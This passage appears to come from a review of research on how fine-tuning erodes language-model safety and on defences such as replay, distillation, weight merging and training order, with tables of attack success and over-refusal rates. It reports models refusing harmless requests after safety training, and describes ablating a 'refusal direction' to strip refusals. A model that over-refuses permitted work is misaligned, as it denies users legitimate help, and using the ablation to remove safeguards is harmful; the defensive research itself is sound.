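| Summaries, code, science | 68.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
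| Summaries, science, code | 68.3% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Both models ended less safe in every task order, with an average final attack success rate (ASR) of 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The last task made a large difference. Final ASR averaged 75.4% for Mistral and 47.7% for Llama when science questions came last, compared with 62.5% and 22.1% when code came last.

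The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Fine-tuning on science questions raised Llama's attack success rate by about 5 points when it was the first task and by 13 or 22 points when it was the last. A company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly therefore can't predict the total loss of safety by testing each task separately.

Training on code as the last task lowered the attack success rate in all four runs, by up to 15 points. The model may have recovered some safety, but an increase in unusable answers could also have lowered the rate, since an automatic judge labelled the answers and nobody checked its labels by hand.

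Random variation probably doesn't explain the differences between orders, since the standard deviation across three random seeds for the first order was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. Safety can also erode without a variety of tasks. Fine-tuning on three successive sets of code examples, with a third as much data in total, raised ASR by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. All these runs used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, and a lower rate might have caused less erosion.

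### Written answers or the original model's scores

The next table compares over-refusal under the four loss settings on XSTest and on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful. Each figure is an average over the first three orders in the table above.

| Model | Replay loss | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
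| | none | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | none | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | written answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training on written answers almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the OR-Bench-Hard requests. Llama already refused most of these, so the increase in over-refusal is easier to see on XSTest, where Llama's rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

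Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, including their faults. Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Fine-tuning without replay had reduced Llama's refusal rate on those harmless requests to 11.1%, so distillation also reversed a change that some users would have welcomed.

Using both losses worked better for Llama than for Mistral. Compared with using written answers alone, Llama's ASR was almost as low, and its over-refusal on XSTest was less than half as high. Mistral also refused fewer harmless requests, but its ASR rose from 1.0% to 7.1%.

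The effects of the two losses aren't additive. Training on written answers lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points when used alone, but by only 39.6 points when added to distillation. Much of this difference is unavoidable, because distillation alone had already lowered ASR to 46.7%, leaving at most 46.7 points to remove. XSTest provides better evidence, since training on written answers raised Mistral's over-refusal by 25.2 points alone but by 9.4 points when added to distillation.

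Extra training can't explain the gains from replay. The replay runs made 1,032 updates per task, compared with 936 without replay. But a control with the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs, and no replay losses, had an average ASR within about 3 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

Using both losses also nearly removed the effect of task order. Final ASR across all six orders stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama. On another set of harmful requests, however, Llama's average ASR was 4.7%, slightly above the original 4.1%.

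Scores on the new tasks did not reveal the over-refusal. Mistral's final code score averaged between 53.2 and 54.1 out of 100 with every loss setting. A company that tested only its own tasks and harmful requests would probably choose the written answers and learn about the over-refusal from its customers.

A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. With written answers, ASR fell from 2.1% to 1.2%, while over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 79.0% to 91.6%. Distillation left ASR at 2.1% and raised over-refusal to 82.4%.

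### The balance within the buffer

Adding helpful answers to the buffer can reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced the 70:30 buffer with one containing 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, and fine-tuned Mistral with both losses in two of the orders.

| Order of tasks | Harmful : harmless | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code | 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
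| | 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science | 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| | 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points, but Mistral still refused about half of these harmless requests, compared with 13% before fine-tuning. The buffer stayed at 500 examples, so adding helpful answers meant removing refusals, and either change could explain the results. The researchers never varied the buffer's size, so the experiment doesn't show whether 100 examples would have given similar protection with less over-refusal.

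### The refusal direction

Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activations can control whether the model refuses a request. If fine-tuning changes this direction, developers might be able to detect safety erosion by measuring the change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated the direction at one layer by subtracting the average activation for 112 harmless requests from the average for 112 harmful ones. They did this before and after fine-tuning and compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not changed.

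The cosine predicted safety poorly. Without replay, Mistral had a cosine of 0.737 and an ASR of 69.6%. With written answers, the cosine was similar, at 0.718, but ASR was 1.0%. Distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.976, but ASR was still 46.7%.

The researchers also tested whether refusals still depended on the direction. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced every activation $x$ with

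$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top x),$$

which removes the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat r$. In the original Llama model, this eliminated 69% of refusals on 60 harmful requests. After distillation it eliminated 71%, but after training on written answers only 6%. The retrained model may refuse through several directions, or through one that is easier to find at another layer. Either way, a tool that monitored only the original direction would miss most of what controls its refusals.

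### Choosing which examples to replay

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* which safety examples are most useful when a developer can add only a few. They sorted the safety data from Bianchi and colleagues' earlier study by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then added 50 examples of one kind at a time to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness more than the other three kinds did: safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers.

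Next, they selected such refusals evenly from every harm category and compared them with randomly selected safety examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on jailbreaks from SALAD-Bench, which was about 58% without safety data.

| Safety examples | Safety share | ASR, random selection | ASR, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
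| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most with 100 to 150 safety examples. With 500, it made a difference of less than one point, so a developer with plenty of safety data gains little from selecting it this way. Adding more examples generally increased over-refusal.

The main experiments started from Llama 2 7B, apparently the pretrained version. If so, they measured how quickly a model learns to refuse rather than how well it keeps refusing. In a smaller test on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.70 with 100 balanced refusals and 0.83 with a random selection.

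The study's abstract understates the amount of safety data used by a factor of ten. Both this version and the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025), report a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but the results tables show that this reduction took 100 safety examples added to 20,000 others, or 0.5%. The 41% is also relative to using no safety data, and 100 random safety examples already achieved a 22% reduction.

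The method in *DataRx* chooses examples according to what a particular model lacks. The researchers first average the model's internal states for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points, $C_r^l$ and $C_c^l$, at each layer $l$. For a request $x$ with answer $y$, they then calculate

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(x,y),C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(x,y),C_c^l\big)\Big],$$

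where $h^l(x,y)$ is the internal state at the end of the answer and $N$ is the number of layers. A higher value means that the answer is more like a refusal. The score of a safety example is $R(x,y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x,y_{\text{model}})$, where $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the answer in the dataset and $y_{\text{model}}$ is the model's own. The method selects the examples with the highest scores, which tend to be harmful requests that the model doesn't yet refuse clearly.

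The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Safety dataset | No safety data | Random | Balanced refusals | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| | BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
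| Qwen2.5 7B | Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| | BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% |
| | BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. Some of the dataset's answers are unsafe. One low-scoring example goes along with a user's idea of slipping an insect into someone's food. A developer who mixes a public dataset into fine-tuning without reading it could therefore make the model less safe.

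The balanced refusals, chosen with Pham and colleagues' method, are a fairer comparison for the scoring method than random selection, which is too weak because it includes answers other than refusals of harmful requests, while scoring considers only those refusals. Scoring improved on the balanced refusals by 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails, but by only 1 to 3 with Aegis. Scoring is thus most useful when a dataset contains many poor examples.

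Even well-chosen safety examples protected the models better after some tasks than after others. With the highest-scoring Aegis examples, Llama's ASR was at most 1.2% after five of the tasks, but 15.0% after code generation and 10.6% after translation. One possible reason is that answers in those two tasks are longer, so refusals make up a smaller share of the training tokens, but the researchers didn't test this.

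They argue that a model learns little from requests it already refuses. In one of their tests, where every safety example had the same refusal as its answer, training on requests the model had previously answered harmfully reduced ASR more than training on requests it had already refused. Yet Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed only harmful requests that the original model had refused, and the written answers still cut Mistral's ASR from 52.1% to 1.0%. A few hundred such examples may be enough if the replay loss has a high weight, but they may also teach the model to refuse too broadly, which would fit the heavy over-refusal in that experiment.

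### Generating a substitute for the original safety data

Replay would ideally use the developer's own safety data, but even developers who publish a model's weights rarely release it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) generate a substitute from the aligned model itself. They tell the model that it once refused a request in a particular area, such as cybercrime, and ask it to repeat the request. They also supply the first few words of the reply, which the model completes with an invented request. They repeat this for 38 areas and filter out duplicates, irrelevant requests and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable.

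The model then answers the requests it generated. A safety classifier flags the unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10%, and the researchers replace these with safe ones. They take half of the replay data from the corrected examples, if there are enough, and half from the others.

They fine-tuned four models on five tasks, with safety data making up 10% of each mixture. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the tasks and four safety tests.

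| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original safety data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | – | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | – | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | – | 13.68% |

The generated data improved safety in all four models and avoided the damage that BeaverTails caused in three of them. It was clearly better than Aegis in OLMo 2 and Llama, but similar to it in the other models.

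Most of Llama's improvement came from correcting its unsafe answers. Its average rate of harmful answers was 5.91% with the raw generated data, hardly better than with no safety data. Removing the unsafe examples lowered it to 4.99%, while correcting them lowered it to 0.58%. Like distillation, replaying a model's own answers mainly preserves existing behaviour, whereas the corrected answers teach refusals the model lacked.

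OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models with public safety data, so it is the only one that allows a direct comparison between the generated data and the original. The two performed equally well, but OLMo 2 gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time even with no safety data, so it is unclear whether the generated data would match the original in a model that needs more protection.

The substitute data also differs considerably from the original. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its requests scored 0.46 and its answers 0.65, while three public datasets averaged 0.29 and 0.24 respectively. Fang and colleagues nevertheless call the mismatch between requests minimal when they apply Chen and colleagues' bound on how much safety is lost by using substitute data.

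Most task scores changed by less than one point, but Mistral's accuracy on a test of pronoun meaning fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. The researchers measured task accuracy and harmful answers, but not whether the models refused more harmless requests.

### When a larger share makes a model less safe

The earlier results from *DataRx* show that adding more BeaverTails data, and in some cases more Aegis data, can raise ASR. Fang and colleagues saw a similar effect with their generated data. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics with 10% safety data, Llama gave harmful answers to 0.86% of the requests in one safety test. With 30% safety data, it did so for 8.07%. When the fine-tuning used harder mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.62% to 4.54% with the same increase in safety data.

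Fang and colleagues suggest that too much additional data introduces noise. A simpler possibility is that the examples become less useful on average as more are added. If a method adds the highest-scoring examples first, a larger share of the training mix will include lower-scoring ones. If a method depends on corrected answers, those may run out, and the rest would be the model's own answers, which helped Llama little. Testing this would require raising the share while keeping the same balance of examples.

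### Other ways to retain the original behaviour

A company that aligned a model itself can replay the original safety data during later fine-tuning. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Unforgotten Safety*, using methods from continual learning, which aims to teach models new tasks without making them forget old ones. They aligned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics, film-review classification or code.

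Three of their methods use a buffer of safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. *Dark Experience Replay* uses distillation on the buffer, as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's later experiment. *A-GEM* projects the task gradient when it conflicts with the safety gradient. *Refresh Learning* briefly unlearns before each replay update to keep the model from memorising old examples too closely.

The other three don't replay safety examples. *Elastic Weight Consolidation* (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that matter for safety:

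$$L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the aligned model's value for weight $i$, and the Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how important that weight is. *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) keeps the model's last hidden states on the new task's data close to those of the aligned model. *MagMax* merges the models after training. For each weight, it compares the changes made by alignment and by the new task and keeps the larger one.

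The table shows results when the new data contained nothing harmful. ASR is the average over three safety tests, and the other columns give the percentage of task problems solved correctly.

| Method | Mathematics: ASR | Correct | Reviews: ASR | Correct | Code: ASR | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
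| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Only the three methods with a buffer kept ASR below 2% on every task. A-GEM had the best overall balance on this harmless data, losing about two points in mathematics and nothing on the other tasks. EWC barely protected the model during training on mathematics, but it prevented much of the learning on code.

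Distillation worked much better here than it did for Mistral in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, probably because the model it preserved was already much safer. Alssum and colleagues also safety-trained a Mistral model before fine-tuning it. When 10% of the new data was harmful, the model's ASR was 7.1% after fine-tuning with distillation and 83.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The better replay loss therefore depends partly on whether the starting model's behaviour is worth preserving.

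The researchers measured over-refusal only in runs with 10% harmful data. Llama refused about 1% of harmless requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 9% to 16% after distillation, and 1% to 3% after LwF. However, the paper lists the same ASR for LwF on all three tasks with and without harmful data, which may be a copying error, so the LwF results need checking. With 20% harmful data, LwF's ASR on the mathematics task rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for distillation.

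In one test, a small buffer of safety examples was enough for distillation to keep ASR low. After fine-tuning on mathematics with 10% harmful data, ASR was 3.5% with 50 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. The 50-example buffer was 1% the size of the task dataset. The test didn't include supervised replay, which may need a different number of examples.

### Merging weights without safety data

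A company with no suitable safety data can fine-tune the model normally and then partly reverse the change. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, do this by averaging the aligned weights $\theta_{\text{aligned}}$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

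The number $\lambda$ is now the proportion of the fine-tuning change to keep, not a penalty weight. The company can test several values without retraining.

The earlier one-parameter example shows why merging can work. With a 50% share of safety data, the aligned model has $x=0.05$, and fine-tuning on the task alone moves it to $x=1$. This lowers the task loss from 0.45 to 0 but raises the safety loss from 0.02 to 10. Halfway between the two models, the task loss is 0.11 and the safety loss is 2.7, so merging keeps 75% of the task improvement and undoes 73% of the safety damage. For any two convex losses, the halfway point keeps at least half of the improvement and undoes at least half of the damage, but the losses of real networks aren't convex.

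Farn and colleagues tested merging on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, code or the use of software tools. Merging often brought ASR close to the aligned model's level while maintaining or improving performance on the new task. Dropout and weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting, lowered ASR only slightly. Merging also restored much of Llama's ability to follow precise instructions, which had declined most after fine-tuning on reasoning and medical data.

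They chose $\lambda$ by performance on the new task, so the method needs no safety data, even for tuning. But this doesn't guarantee an acceptable level of safety, so a company would still have to test the merged model on harmful requests. The researchers didn't compare merging with replay or measure over-refusal. They also warn that the merged model can inherit unsafe behaviour from the aligned one.

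SafeLoRA, the weight-adjustment method, also needs no safety examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it after fine-tuning without replay in the same three orders. For Llama, it reduced average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. For Mistral, ASR rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. These results used a threshold of 0.5 to decide which weight changes to adjust. In a separate run on one order, raising the threshold to 1.0 lowered Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, but the researchers didn't measure how well the adjusted model retained the new tasks.

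## The order of safety and helpfulness training

Replay and merging both depend on whoever fine-tunes a model after release. A developer can also try to make safety last by changing the order of training before release. The developer can choose whether safety training comes before or after helpfulness training, whether the two happen in separate stages or together, and how to arrange the safety examples within a stage.

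### Safety before or after a capability task

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado varied the order of later tasks, which users choose. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, instead varied the position of the safety task. They trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B model for 100 updates on one task and 100 on another, then repeated this in the reverse order. They defined the *forgetting* of the first task, A, as

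$$\text{Acc}_A(\theta_A) - \text{Acc}_A(\theta_{AB}),$$

where $\theta_A$ is the model trained only on A and $\theta_{AB}$ is the same model after further training on task B.

The three capability tasks were ARC (grade-school science questions), CommonsenseQA and the yes-or-no questions of CommonsenseQA 2.0. In the safety task ToxiGenQA, the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not toxic. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social stereotypes. In SaFeRDialogues, the model must reply gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each task lost when it came first, averaged over three random seeds. A negative number means accuracy rose.

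| Capability task | Safety task | Capability lost when first | Safety lost when first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.10 | 6.87 |
| | BBQ | 1.02 | 43.45 |
| | SaFeRDialogues | 0.38 | 3.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.05 | 3.98 |
| | BBQ | 16.87 | 46.85 |
| | SaFeRDialogues | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGenQA | 9.29 | 38.05 |
| | BBQ | 7.37 | 13.52 |
| | SaFeRDialogues | −1.00 | 4.36 |

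In all nine pairs, the safety task's score fell more than the capability task's, with average drops of 17.9 and 3.8 points. Training on ARC (capability) and then BBQ (safety) produced a model that scored 76.2% on ARC and 97.7% on BBQ. Reversing the order raised the ARC score by 1.4 points, to 77.6%, but lowered the BBQ score by 43.1 points, to 54.6%.

However, the model had little accuracy to lose on some of the capability tasks. It scored only about 61% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 after training on it, compared with about 50% for guessing. Later training on BBQ removed two thirds of that 11-point advantage. When BBQ came first, training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 removed only about a fifth of BBQ's advantage over guessing. In this pair, the model lost a larger share of what it had learned about the capability task than of what it had learned about BBQ.

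Safety fell most when the two tasks had similar answer formats. ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 both have two possible answers, while BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all use lettered choices. Excluding SaFeRDialogues, safety fell by an average of 42.8 points in the three pairs with matching formats and 8.1 points in the three mismatched pairs. In BBQ, the correct answer is "can't answer" when the question gives too little information, whereas ARC questions always have a definite answer. A model that never chose "can't answer" but got everything else right would score about 50% on an evenly split test, close to the 54.6% and 51.2% that the models scored after training on ARC and CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues also observed that models did much worse on the questions without enough information. The later tasks may therefore have taught the model to always pick a definite answer, which on BBQ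 is often a stereotype.

The drop in accuracy also differed between demographic groups. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell 10 points more for the worst-affected group than overall. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell the most after all three capability tasks.

None of these safety tasks teaches refusals. The researchers avoided the chat version of Llama 2 because its refusals could have interfered with their measurements, and they didn't test harmful requests. Their results are evidence about recognising toxicity and bias, and only indirectly about attack success rate (ASR).

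### Why a steep loss should come last

Ung and colleagues explain the difference between orders by the curvature of the first task's loss. Like Springer and colleagues, they use a quadratic approximation for the damage from moving the weights by $\Delta\theta$:

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\rho\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\rho$ is its largest eigenvalue. They found much larger values of $\rho$ after training on ToxiGenQA and BBQ than after the capability tasks. Across the tasks, this curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though with only six tasks other differences could be responsible. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting, as the bound predicts for larger changes in the weights.

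In the earlier one-parameter example, the safety loss is much steeper than the task loss, so training on safety last does far less damage than training on the task last. It ends with a task loss of only 0.5, whereas the reverse order ends with a safety loss of 10.

This advice helps developers order their own training stages, but it cannot protect a released model, because users' fine-tuning comes after the developer's last stage. A user who has some safety data can add another safety stage. In a third round of training, 5% of the original safety examples, or about 110, nearly restored accuracy on the safety tasks but slightly reduced it on the capability tasks.

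### Safety training that persisted in tool use

Safety training worked much better when it came first in an experiment with models that use software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model calls tools and another model simulates their results. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one, the user asks for a patient's metformin dose to be increased but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the medical record, but after safety training it asked the user for the missing information.

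A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B all scored poorly on safety at first, despite their developers' safety training. Plaut therefore gave them new safety training before testing whether helpfulness training would undo it.

Plaut used direct preference optimization (DPO) with LoRA to train the models on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other in both orders, or on the average of the two scores. Each training example paired two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing, with three random splits. The same judge never scored both a trained model and its training data.

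If $S$ is a model's safety score, the *persistence* of safety training is

$$\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}.$$

A persistence of 1 means that helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means that the model ended no safer than one trained only for helpfulness. For Phi 4 at one training setting, the safety score was 2.66 after safety training alone, 2.39 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, and 1.55 after helpfulness training alone. Persistence was therefore $(2.39-1.55)/(2.66-1.55) = 0.76$.

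On average across the four models, 84% of the safety gain remained at both values of $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls how strongly training discourages changes from the starting model. Results for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. Only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after later safety training at $\beta=0.05$, and 4% at $\beta=0.1$. The table gives average scores for $\beta=0.05$, the stronger training setting, calculated from the published results for each model and judge.

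| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both together | 2.13 | 1.67 |

The order of the stages made little difference to the final model. Training for safety first gave a slightly safer model here, but a slightly less safe one at $\beta=0.1$, scoring 2.05 against 2.12.

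The helpfulness training also had little effect. On its own, it left average helpfulness unchanged, and it raised the helpfulness of the safety-trained models by only 0.14. Plaut mentions ineffective helpfulness training as a possible explanation for the persistence of safety but is sceptical of it. These averages make that explanation more plausible, because training that barely improves helpfulness is a weak test of whether safety persists.

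Persistence also varied between judges. For Phi 4, it was 97% in runs judged by Qwen 3 32B and 62% in runs judged by GPT-5 mini. The two judges scored different trained models, so the difference could come from either the judge or the training data.

Across all the trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a single descending line ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both goals together moved models along this line, not above it, even though the training data included attempts by models such as GPT-5.1 that were both safe and helpful. Too little data could explain why the models didn't learn to do both, since the combined training set contained only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the judge, while the separate sets had more than 10,000 each.

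### Why refusals and cautious tool use may differ

Benign fine-tuning has weakened refusals in many chat models, and these results may differ because the tasks differ. Everyday instruction data reinforces the habit of answering every request, which conflicts directly with refusing. In many ToolEmu tasks, a model can be both careful and useful. Looking up missing information before acting typically scores 3 for both safety and helpfulness, and offering the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated among the recorded attempts ($R^2 = 0.01$), so many helpfulness examples may not have trained the model to be less careful.

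Plaut suggests that safety training may have produced models already close to a local optimum for helpfulness. If so, further training would have changed them little. The shallow-alignment explanation may also apply less to tool use, because caution there involves a series of decisions about what to check and when to act, while a chat refusal often depends on its first few words. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

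The training method could matter too. DPO penalises large changes from the model a stage starts from, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such penalty. Plaut replies that the first stage had the same penalty and still changed the models much more than the second did. This is evidence against the penalty being the whole explanation, but the two stages used different data and started from different models. The second stage also used the same tasks as the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether caution would persist after fine-tuning on unrelated data such as Alpaca.

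### Training on both objectives together

If each stage undoes part of the one before, a developer could combine them. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this for DPO and SFT in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. They judge a model by a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight $w$ on DPO and $1-w$ on SFT. They prove that, for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a constant distance above the lowest possible value of this sum for every $w$ between 0 and 1, however long training continues.

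In the one-parameter example, the safety and task losses each have a weight of one half. Training on the task last ends at a weighted loss of 5, while the best achievable value is 0.24. More steps only bring the model closer to the minimum of the task loss. Training on safety last gives a weighted loss of 0.25. The theorem shows only that sequential training can fail badly on some datasets, so it may still work well on others.

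Training on a weighted sum of two objectives in each update takes more computation than training on them in turn. Fernando and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation by using only one objective at a time. In their ALRIGHT method, each update uses preference data with probability $w$ and SFT data otherwise. On average, this has the same effect as using the weighted sum, as in an ordinary data mixture. They prove that when only the final layer's weights are trained, the gap between the weighted sum and its best value shrinks at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates. A second method, MAXRIGHT, instead chooses whichever objective currently has the larger weighted gap to its own best value.

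The experiments used Llama 3 8B, with preference data from HH-RLHF and Alpaca instructions answered by GPT-4. A judge preferred the sequentially trained models' answers to those in the preference dataset 57% to 66% of the time, depending on the balance between the objectives. The rate was 82% to 88% with a weighted sum of the objectives in every update, 86% to 88% with ALRIGHT and 84% to 87% with MAXRIGHT. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test differed by at most about three points. The weighted sum increased training time by up to 58%, while the two alternating methods added little.

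These results concern general preferences rather than safety. Fernando and colleagues did not measure ASR or fine-tune the finished models on a new task. Joint training might therefore give a better model at release without making its refusals more durable.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes unified fine-tuning, which also combines the stages by training for instruction following and alignment with a single objective. It reports that merging the weights of two models did not reduce forgetting during post-training, in contrast to Farn and colleagues' results on safety.

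In translation experiments, Choi and colleagues added a small dataset to the mixture only in a short final phase. Their results support keeping one early stage separate and mixing the data at the end. They reset the learning rate and optimizer between the stages, but neither the same reset with an unchanged mixture nor stronger dropout achieved the same improvement. Part of the benefit came from the better starting model that the first stage provided.

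For an alignment mixture, this would mean training on general instructions first and then on general and safety data together. The theory of joint training also favours ending with both kinds of data. But Choi and colleagues studied only languages, and translation into Romanian doesn't conflict with translation into French the way refusing a request conflicts with answering it.

### From easy to hard within the safety stage

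Even with a fixed set of safety examples and a fixed number of updates, the arrangement of the examples can affect the result. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, developed a method called Staged-Competence that trains on easier examples before harder ones. It has four steps:

1. The untrained model answers each request. An example is easy if this answer is more similar to the safe answer in the dataset than to the unsafe one.
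2. The developer sorts the examples from easy to hard and divides them into three equal groups.
3. The model trains on one group at a time. Within each group, it starts with the easiest examples and gradually gains access to the rest.
4. After each group, the current model becomes the new reference model for DPO, so the next stage penalises changes from that model and not from the original.

If $e(\cdot)$ converts an answer to a vector that represents its meaning, the score in the first step is

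$$m = \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y^+)\big) - \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y^-)\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's own answer, $y^+$ the safe answer and $y^-$ the unsafe one. In the third step, the fraction of the group available after $t$ of $T$ updates is approximately $\sqrt{t/T}$. Half of the examples are available after a quarter of the updates.

The researchers first had to clean the data, because changing the training order could not correct examples that rewarded the wrong answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used preference dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the source of Fernando and colleagues' preference data, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

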